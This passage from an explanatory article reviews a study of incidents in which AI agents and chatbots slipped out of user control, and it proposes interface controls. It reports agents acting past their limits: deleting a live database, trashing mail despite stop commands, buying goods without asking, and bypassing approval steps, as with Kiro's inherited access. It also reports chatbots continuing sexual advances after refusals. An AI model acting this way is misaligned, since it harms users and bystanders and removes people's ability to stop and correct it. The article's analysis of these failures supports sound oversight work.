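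PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of this happened, and the account rests on Yue's own posts. The code change doesn't prove her story, but it fits the most puzzling part. It is less clear how much she lost. Wang and colleagues write that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails, but the agent reported that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds. Archived mail is not lost, and people can usually recover trashed mail for a while.

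Afterwards, the agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to get approval first. If that rule is only more text for the model to read, it is the same kind of safeguard as the one that had just failed.

### Refusals that a chatbot ignored

An override can fail even when the assistant has no access to files or money. In 2023, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it made unwanted sexual advances. Some said it continued, or became more insistent, after they explicitly refused.

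These users knew what was happening and said no, which is the control a conversation normally provides. Wang and colleagues point out that the chatbot received the objection but generated further advances anyway. Users could close the app, but that wouldn't change how the chatbot behaved in the next conversation. Someone who had come to depend on the chatbot for company would have to choose between putting up with the advances and giving up the chatbot.

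The evidence consists of users' complaints, so we can't tell how many refusals the chatbot respected. In a similar but better-documented case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist in February 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. For two hours he kept trying to return it to ordinary searches. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which shortened such episodes but didn't give users a way to change the subject.

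### How failures change with more autonomy

Wang and colleagues found all 12 failure modes at both levels of autonomy, but the failures took different forms.

| Failure mode | Low-autonomy example | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Amazon's Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee | Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared |
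| Boundary violation | Playground AI lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional headshot | Operator bought eggs when Fowler wanted a price |
| No timely intervention | Apple's software announced the winner of a darts final before the match | A Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| No effective repair | Microsoft's Copilot repeated false accusations against a journalist three days after their removal | An agent took a stranger off a gym's waiting list and could not put them back |

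A failure at low autonomy is usually an output that someone can dispute or ignore, but at high autonomy it has often changed something before anyone sees it. The change may also affect people who never used the agent. The person on the gym's waiting list, for example, was not asked to approve the agent's action and had no way to stop it.

The line between low and high autonomy is not always clear. The couple with the Alexa took no part in sending the recording, yet theirs counts as a low-autonomy incident. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some of the contrast between the levels may reflect differences between older and newer products. Every mode occurs at both levels partly because the researchers built the modes from a mixture of low- and high-autonomy incidents and kept adjusting them until the incidents fitted.

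Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. The cases support this. With a separate test database, Replit's agent could have made the same mistake without touching live data. But how often users need such protection still depends heavily on the model. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions far more often than its successor when neither had instructions on when to ask.

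### Controls between delegating and switching off

Many people in these incidents could only let the agent carry on or shut it down entirely. Those who regained control often had to do so from outside the conversation. Yue went to another device. A German man whose Alexa was playing music at full volume at two in the morning could not stop it from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. When Figma's design tool kept producing copies of Apple's weather app, the company disabled the feature for all users.

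Wang and colleagues call for controls between those extremes that let a user limit what an agent will do, stop it partway, and reverse what it has done. They suggest designers ask of each feature what users know about the agent's authority, what they can see while it runs, how long they have before an action takes effect, and what permissions the agent carries into the next task. An agent planning a party might be allowed to compare venues but not pay, or might hold each payment for an hour so that the user could cancel it. A similar delay before deletions became permanent would have helped the company that lost its database in nine seconds.

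An extra approval step may not be enough, because agents can bypass it and tired users approve requests without checking them. OpenAI's agent Operator skipped its approval step. Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed one in December 2025 because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. Production changes normally needed approval from two people, but with that access Kiro deleted and recreated a system on its own, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

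The recommendation is sensible. Wang and colleagues conclude that few interfaces offered these controls, but they looked only at interfaces involved in a failure, so the incidents can't show how rare the controls are overall. Claude Code already has several such controls, and most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had a documented way to pause or stop.

### What incident records leave out

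Public records of these incidents over-represent severe harm, consumer products, stories in English and people with an audience. Fowler writes a newspaper column, Lemkin posted about his experiment on social media as it unfolded, and Yue's job made her story newsworthy. Most people who lose $31 to an agent would complain only to their bank, or might not notice the loss. Failures that companies catch internally also seldom appear in public records.

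Even a well-known incident may be poorly documented. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's case, *Incident 1542* (2026), relies on one news article. The entry mentions the repeated stop commands, the compaction and the computer she had to reach, but not what she typed or that a working stop word existed, so a reader could conclude that OpenClaw had no stop command. Incomplete records may also explain the low count for limited visibility, 38 of 695, since researchers can't code what a screen didn't show unless somebody described the screen.

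Wang and colleagues recommend that each record include the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint before the harm, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed. Neither collection records these now. Records of failed stops would be more useful if they also included the user's exact words and the time between the command and the agent's last action, because a designer needs both to fix the failure.
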